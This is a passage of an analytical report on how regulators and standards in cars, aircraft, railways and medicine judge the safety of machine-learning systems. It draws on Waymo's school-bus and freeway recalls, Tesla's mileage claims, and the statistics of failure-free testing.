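At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software correction could not have prevented this, because the mistake was the remote assistant's.

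On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The agency has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing.

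The correction therefore did not stop the violations, though it may have removed the fault Waymo described. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation. In November the query was still open, with no finding on the correction or on the cause of the later incidents, and the NTSB had not published a final report.

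### Why the average did not reveal the error

None of these incidents counted in Waymo's crash comparison, because no car hit anyone. Even if they had been crashes, Waymo's average might still have looked good. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 68 for human drivers. If each of the 12 cited cars had also injured a child, the total would have been 24, still about 65 percent below the human figure.

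For a child getting off a school bus, as for the woman on the scooter, the average matters less than the rate of one particular failure, in this case how often a Waymo fails to wait when it meets a stopped bus. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. If they met one every 10,000 miles, they had about 1,800 encounters in those two months, and 12 violations would be a failure rate of 0.7 percent. If they met one every 100,000 miles, the rate would be nearly 7 percent.

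In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the exact software version in each incident, the part played by remote assistants, and every relevant design change since March 2020. The agency was investigating whether one behaviour was a defect, so a low overall crash rate did not settle the question.

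A fleet this large can test a correction fairly quickly if somebody counts the right events. Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the fleet would have to drive 4.5 million miles without a citation to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. That would take just over two weeks of driving in term time. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that level would take 45 million miles without a citation, or more than five months at the pace of late 2025.

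NHTSA also investigates single crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Investigators have to determine whether a crash like this involved an error that would recur.

### What Tesla's mileage can support

Tesla has driven far fewer miles without anybody in the car to supervise. In July 2026 it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (quoted in Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The total passed 1 million in early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that figure included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous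 Miles*).

The table shows the most that could be concluded from each distance if the cars had no event of the relevant kind. For injury crashes, it uses Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service began. These are 3.25 injury crashes and 0.17 serious ones per million miles. For deaths, it uses RAND's national rate of 0.0109 per million miles.

| Driverless miles without an event | Highest rate still plausible, per million miles (95% confidence) | Claims of beating human drivers that this could support |
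|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | 7.9 | none |
| 1 million | 3.0 | injury crashes, barely |
| 10 million | 0.30 | injury crashes |
| 271.3 million | 0.011 | injury crashes and serious crashes, and very nearly deaths |

Human drivers in Austin would have had about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and would have had none 29 percent of the time. Tesla could therefore often have made its July announcement even if its fleet drove no better than people do. Ten million driverless miles would be enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, if Tesla published the crashes and the supervised share of the miles. The same distance could only rule out a death rate more than 27 times the national average.

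A bare count of crashes is just as hard to interpret. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less. The two that caused injuries happened during faster trials with a test driver. Operators have to report even slight contact to NHTSA, whereas most human drivers who scrape a bumper never call the police. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims, and cites IIHS's view that current data collection is inadequate for continuous monitoring.

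### Miles from old software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo defends combining them, arguing that smaller groups would give less precise results and that researchers routinely combine data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to measure the effect of the technology. It also points out that most of the miles are recent. About 63 percent date from after July 2025.

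The crash record is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars has so far reduced injuries, but weaker evidence of how the next release will behave. The school-bus error first appeared with the August 2025 release, so the more than 100 million miles driven before then could not have revealed it. Waymo relies on a separate process to approve new software and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

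A pooled rate can also hide a bad release. Suppose a release stays on the road for six weeks, covers 24 million miles and has twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would cause about 16 extra injury crashes, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, which is still inside the table's confidence interval.

Six weeks are enough to judge one release on some outcomes if analysts keep its miles separate. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes in the 24 million miles driven in that time, so a release that was no safer would stand out. They would have only five serious crashes, which is just enough to learn something if the release has none. At the national rate, they would cause about 0.25 deaths, so no single release will be on the road long enough to compare deaths directly.

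### New cities and new roads

Waymo argues that its results have stayed consistent as it has expanded. The reductions in injury crashes in the five areas with results range from 65 to 90 percent, which is evidence that a sixth area would see a reduction too. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no earlier opinion would put the chance of that at six in seven. But the rule assumes that the next city is much like the others, and a snowy city would not be. The company already serves 11 US cities, according to NetChoice, so passengers in several of them are relying on results from elsewhere.

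Insurers must set prices in a new city before it has produced many claims. They usually use credibility weighting, which combines the local record with experience from other places and gives the local record more weight as it grows. The same approach would suit a safety estimate, although it works poorly for an error that exists only in the new city.

Waymo cars made errors of that sort on freeways. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

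The dates show how one error recurs across a fleet when many cars meet the same conditions. If these 13 events had been independent and spread evenly over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on any given day would have been less than one in ten million. Driving millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway ramp.

The same spring, a Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, which led to another recall (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive before it had a full software fix. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it began installing the construction-zone update.

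## What regulators and standards accept in four industries

US vehicle makers certify their own products, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Waymo therefore didn't need federal approval of its software before carrying passengers. Carmakers and railways in Europe need approval first, as do aircraft makers everywhere and the makers of most medical devices that use machine learning.

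The table compares the four industries. None of them accepts test statistics alone.

| Industry | Is a failure rate required? | What developers must show about test data | Design evidence still required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | No binding rate | Reasonable coverage of the operating conditions | Safety management system and safety case | Approval authority in Europe and Japan; no federal check before sale in the US |
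| Aircraft | Yes for dangerous failures of a system, no for its software | Completeness and representativeness, under guidance that is not binding | Development assurance, plus similar controls on data and training | Aviation authority |
| Railways | Yes for some technical functions, but only hardware failures are counted | Nothing specific to learned functions | Prescribed development process and safety case | Independent assessor and rail authority |
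| Medicine | No general rate | Similarity to the intended patients, with results for subgroups | Quality system, risk management and software records | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a private certifier in the EU |

### A global rule for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis, as described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national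 law.

The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation requires automated cars to match or exceed the safety of a "competent and careful human driver" but sets no crash rate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (the regulation's term for an assurance case), and monitoring of the cars in service.

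Manufacturers also have a lot of freedom to define a competent and careful driver. According to a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no approach is presumed better. They have to explain their choice and select any data on human drivers appropriately. Even so, two manufacturers could meet the same standard with quite different acceptance criteria. Berk's very different estimates for US roads and German motorways show how much the choice of drivers can matter.

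### What the car rule asks of test data

The passages of R185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require the manufacturer to describe how it finds and selects test scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The manufacturer must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its tests reasonably cover the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together are enough to support the safety case.

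This mainly requires completeness, which is not enough to estimate the failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer describes its ODD by nine yes-or-no conditions and runs one successful test in each of the 512 combinations. Its coverage by that measure is 100 percent, but each success only rules out failure rates above 95 percent in that combination, at 95 percent confidence.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that under the new rule "miles driven is not evidence". The passages it quotes include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence, so this conclusion is too strong. The passages do make it hard to rely on mileage alone, and the school-bus violations are a good reason for that.

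Because countries recognise each other's approvals, one authority's judgement of a safety case can allow sales in many countries. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Mutual recognition is fairly safe for a braking test, because another laboratory would measure nearly the same stopping distance. Two authorities could more easily disagree about whether coverage is reasonable.

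The forum's guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. The working party submitted it for the forum's session of 16 to 20 November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan has collected views from governments and industry on cars in which one learned system handles everything from camera images to steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the common view was that the regulation generally suits such cars and that they need no special treatment, but respondents thought it important to be able to explain failures and trace their causes. That will be hard for the same reasons that the cause of the missed taxiway sign was hard to trace.

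### Why Britain left out a numerical target

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government did not include one in its draft, and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains why.

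Its main reason is that British trials are too small to show with statistical significance, in the short to medium term, whether a car meets such a target. For example, 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 730,000 miles a year. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, those drivers would average about 2.4 injury crashes over that distance, with a 9 percent chance of having none. A year without an injury crash would therefore fall just short of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars were safer than those drivers, and it would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

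The department also found it hard to choose a benchmark, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble collecting data. Collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to demand a measured crash rate before authorisation. The draft also sets no number for the annual review of the whole fleet that the Act requires, and the reasons are weaker there because the cars will be producing data by then.

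The department relies on behaviour instead. It reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on drivers good enough to enter examiner training.

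That inference is risky for a learned system. An examiner who watches a person stop for one school bus can reasonably expect the person to stop for the next. A car that drives past one in 15 stopped school buses, depending on details of the scene, would half the time pass a test with ten different buses. Behavioural tests are useful for finding common weaknesses, but they need as many trials as any other test to support a claim about rare ones.

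Two of the principles cover problems that an average hides. Vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, and any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places. Those data should also adequately represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The last condition may be impossible to meet with crash rates because, as Waymo points out, nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

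### Valet parking, UL 4600 and voluntary guidance

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under its 2022 regulation, which gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The EU limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year until March 2026, when the European Commission removed the limit for automated valet parking. The approval authority now sets pass and fail criteria for a list of test scenarios. In one, testers place an object in the car's path in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp.

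The manufacturer chooses the size of that object. The regulation defines the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to". A system that can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass this test with a larger dummy. The separate duty to avoid all collisions with road users would still apply. The authority can also add tests, but it would first have to notice the omission.

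In the United States, the best-known standard for the safety case of a driverless car is UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the standards organisation UL. It is voluntary and covers the whole product, including its sensors, learned functions, maintenance and interaction with people. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, but doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or a required number of test miles. Developers choose and justify their own criteria, and someone independent of the development team assesses the result. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) notes that many developers draw their safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which connects each claim to its evidence and context.

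UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements of whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. If the claim is that the car waits for stopped school buses, a suitable indicator is the share of stopped buses it passes. A company that tracked this number for each software release would have a good chance of noticing a fault like Waymo's before a school district did.

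The United States had no federal rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA had asked for public comment on the global template that January in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In July it began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case, and it will accept comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China has chosen a mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

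Companies seem to take much the same approach as regulators when deciding whether to release a system. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving systems, found that the companies weigh requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement together, with no universal threshold.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities set limits on failure rates for systems but rely on the development process when assessing software. A learned function does not fit either approach well, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance that keeps the development process and adds statistics.

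The second edition of EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, is not binding. It covers systems that assist a person (level 1) or work in a team with one (level 2), and leaves more independent automation for later. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. EASA uses a W, in which developers verify the trained model on the computers used for training, then verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can change its outputs.

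Developers must describe the ODD through its parameters, show that their data are complete and representative with respect to it, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They must also give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the taxiway signs, is one way to calculate such a bound. The guidance sets no error rate for the model, so each applicant has to derive one from the safety assessment of the aircraft system, as Pai did. EASA also funded a research project, MLEAP, to study how applicants might evaluate data and models in practice.

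In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications with accepted ways of complying (notice NPA 2025-07). It planned a second proposal to adapt them to particular parts of aviation.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard through SAE and EUROCAE, whose documents authorities already accept for conventional aircraft systems. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Levy and Perl write that the EUROCAE group is working with EASA on a way to certify neural networks. The standard is meant to do for learned functions what DO-178C does for code, starting with models that stop learning before they enter service. It was still a draft in 2025. Without an accepted standard, an applicant has to agree on the requirements with the authority for each project.

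### Railways

European rail law sets failure-rate limits that look strict enough for any learned function. Under Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment, a company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing its system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Under explicit estimation, a technical function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect only a few people but kill at least one.

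Those limits do not work as a test of a neural network because, as under IEC 61508, they apply only to the rate of random hardware failures. Engineers rely on safety and quality processes for other failures. Of the three European standards that set out these processes, EN 50126 covers the system's whole life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716 covers software. An independent body assesses the work, and then the EU's rail agency or a national authority authorises the vehicle.

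*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why this is hard to extend to learned functions. The paper discusses IEC 61508, but the rail standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) in much the same way. For each SIL, tables list the methods programmers should use, such as particular kinds of review and testing. A standards committee could write similar tables for training a network, and the new methods ought to be as effective as the old ones at the same level. But nobody has stated how effective the old methods are. The standards don't specify how much a code review reduces the rate of dangerous failures, so a committee can't tell whether a check on training data reduces it equally.

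Adler and Klaes also note that a SIL 4 function may fail on between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ of demands, while models for common classification tasks usually misclassify between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ of cases, even after careful development. This comparison treats every wrong classification as a failure on demand, which is often too pessimistic for a system with several sensors. Adler and Klaes recommend that developers justify their chosen methods in an assurance case for each system, because the argument that prescribed methods lead to safety otherwise goes unstated.

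From 2022 to 2024, the German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, tried to solve this problem for a driverless regional train. Many metros already run without drivers, but they mostly keep people off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors. A regional line has level crossings and open fields, so a perception system has to watch the track in the driver's place.

The project kept the rail standards as the framework and added an argument for the learned part. Its engineers described the train's operating conditions, then listed known weaknesses of machine learning, such as data that leave out some conditions or a model that changes its answer after a small disturbance. They turned each weakness into a checkable requirement and put the results in an assurance case. The assurance case includes test statistics as evidence that a particular weakness is small enough.

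This gives an assessor something definite to examine, but the list of weaknesses may be incomplete, like any list of hazards. The approach also doesn't remove the numerical difficulty that Gleirscher and colleagues found with learned obstacle detection. The project produced methods and a demonstration but no authorised train.

### Medicine

Before allowing a new kind of device on the market, the FDA weighs its probable benefits against its probable risks. For most devices that use machine learning, the maker instead shows that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA does not set a single failure rate, per hour or per patient, that all devices must meet.

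The FDA accepts error rates that can be high by the standards of transport. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's review. In a study of 900 patients at 10 clinics, IDx-DR missed about 13 percent of cases that were more than mild and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the other patients. Many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, and those with a negative result are told to return in a year.

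The second examination helps less than it seems to, because next year's photograph shows the same eye, and whatever made the system miss the damage may well still be there. If misses were independent, a patient with the disease would have less than a 2 percent chance of being missed twice in a row.

The FDA is more specific about test data than about error rates. A draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that the test data represent the patients the device is meant for, including their age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease. It also recommends that makers keep these data independent of the training data, collect them from several clinical sites, and report results for subgroups with confidence intervals. Several sites matter because a model can perform differently from one hospital to another, as Epic's sepsis model did. Subgroup results can still miss a problem if the developer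 doesn't choose the relevant subgroups. For example, reporting the chest X-ray network's results by age, sex and ethnicity could have missed the problem in patients without a drain.

The FDA also has the most developed procedure for changing a model after approval. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

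For example, the maker of a chest X-ray network might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol would state in advance which data the maker will use, how it will keep test images out of training, and what results the new version must achieve. If the new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Setting the pass mark beforehand removes the temptation to adjust it to fit the results, but a weak version can still pass by luck after repeated attempts unless the protocol limits the number of attempts or corrects for it.

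In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies check most devices of this kind before sale.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and sets three duties for high-risk systems that bear directly on statistical validation.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must reduce risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This comes close to requiring an acceptance criterion, but the provider chooses the number. Levy and Perl criticise the main frameworks in the EU, China and the United States for requiring acceptable risk without defining it in measurable terms. They are right about the AI Act, but a single figure for both hiring software and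 surgical robots would make little sense, so the numbers would have to come from standards for particular products.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act allows developers to meet these requirements with a combination of data sets, which eases the conflict between completeness and representativeness. A developer could use a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a second set with many rare cases to look for weaknesses. Delseny and colleagues' working group was divided over whether requirements should apply to training data as well as test data. Article 10 settles this question for the systems it covers by applying its requirements to both.

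Under Article 15, the system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose throughout its life, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. The article doesn't require a confidence interval, so a stated accuracy of 95 percent could come from 40 test cases or 40,000.

At the end of 2026, none of these duties applied to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The general date had been 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products under certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay gives committees time to finish the supporting standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to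 meet the corresponding duties (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

Under the Act's 2024 text, medical devices must meet the three articles directly if an outside body has to assess them. For cars, aircraft and trains, the EU instead has to take the same requirements into account when it writes rules under each industry's laws. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is an example. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to show an authority that its pedestrian detector complies with Article 10, but future vehicle rules may contain a similar duty.

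### From a technical report to requirements

Standards committees are also trying to connect machine learning to functional safety in general. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements for products. It classifies uses of AI by how much they can affect safety, from a network that determines when a machine must stop to one that engineers have fully separated from the safety functions.

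The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a very small model whose behaviour they can fully analyse. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. In Class III, they cannot identify such properties and methods. The taxiway network would probably belong in Class II if its developers could justify the statistical argument and the checks around it. The classification is useful for deciding which projects to abandon early, but an assessor can't use it to decide how much test evidence is enough.

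The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification with requirements in the first part, guidance in the second and examples in the third. It was still in development in 2025. Unlike a report, a specification can set requirements that a customer can put in a contract and an assessor can check. The committee has to decide which methods justify a SIL for a learned function without a measure of how well the older methods work, which is the difficulty Adler and Klaes described. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves each project to build its own argument.

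### Why the answers differ

The severity of a single failure explains much of the contrast between aircraft and medicine. A flight control error can kill hundreds of people, while a missed diagnosis harms one patient. Flight control would therefore need far more testing to validate statistically. By the zero-failure rule, a device that misses none of 19 patients with a disease has been shown, at 95 percent confidence, to detect at least 85 percent of cases. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with the same confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Medical regulators can therefore ask for direct statistical evidence, while aviation regulators have to rely on the development process for the most dangerous functions.

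Severity alone cannot explain the difference, because small harms add up. A diagnostic network used on a million patients a year could injure more people than a rare air crash. Medical regulators accept this risk partly because the alternative is a doctor who also makes mistakes, or no examination at all, whereas a new aircraft system usually replaces one that already works extremely well.

A high error rate is easier to accept when a person can catch the errors. EASA began with systems that assist pilots, and the taxiway detector could have a modest performance target because the crew also look for signs. Radiologists can also overrule a network, provided they don't come to rely on it. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct it, so its manufacturer has to show that it can stop safely by itself.

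A person who takes over at the last moment helps least on a train. A regional train travelling at 140 km/h and braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 840 metres to stop, and human drivers often can't see an obstacle from that distance either. Comparing the system with a driver is therefore more realistic than holding it to an absolute limit of 10⁻⁹, and rail law allows comparison with a similar system. But someone would first have to measure how reliably drivers detect obstacles.

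How easily field data can be gathered affects when regulators can use a failure rate. Waymo's fleet drives enough for NHTSA to find a dangerous behaviour after release and order a recall, and the UN regulation makes in-service monitoring part of the safety argument. A hospital can collect thousands of X-rays quickly, but it may take months to learn which diagnoses were wrong. Airlines fly many hours but have very few accidents to count. Railways have the hardest task, because a train may run for years without meeting a person or a fallen tree on the line. Its recordings then contain thousands of hours of empty track and almost no examples of what the neural network has to detect.
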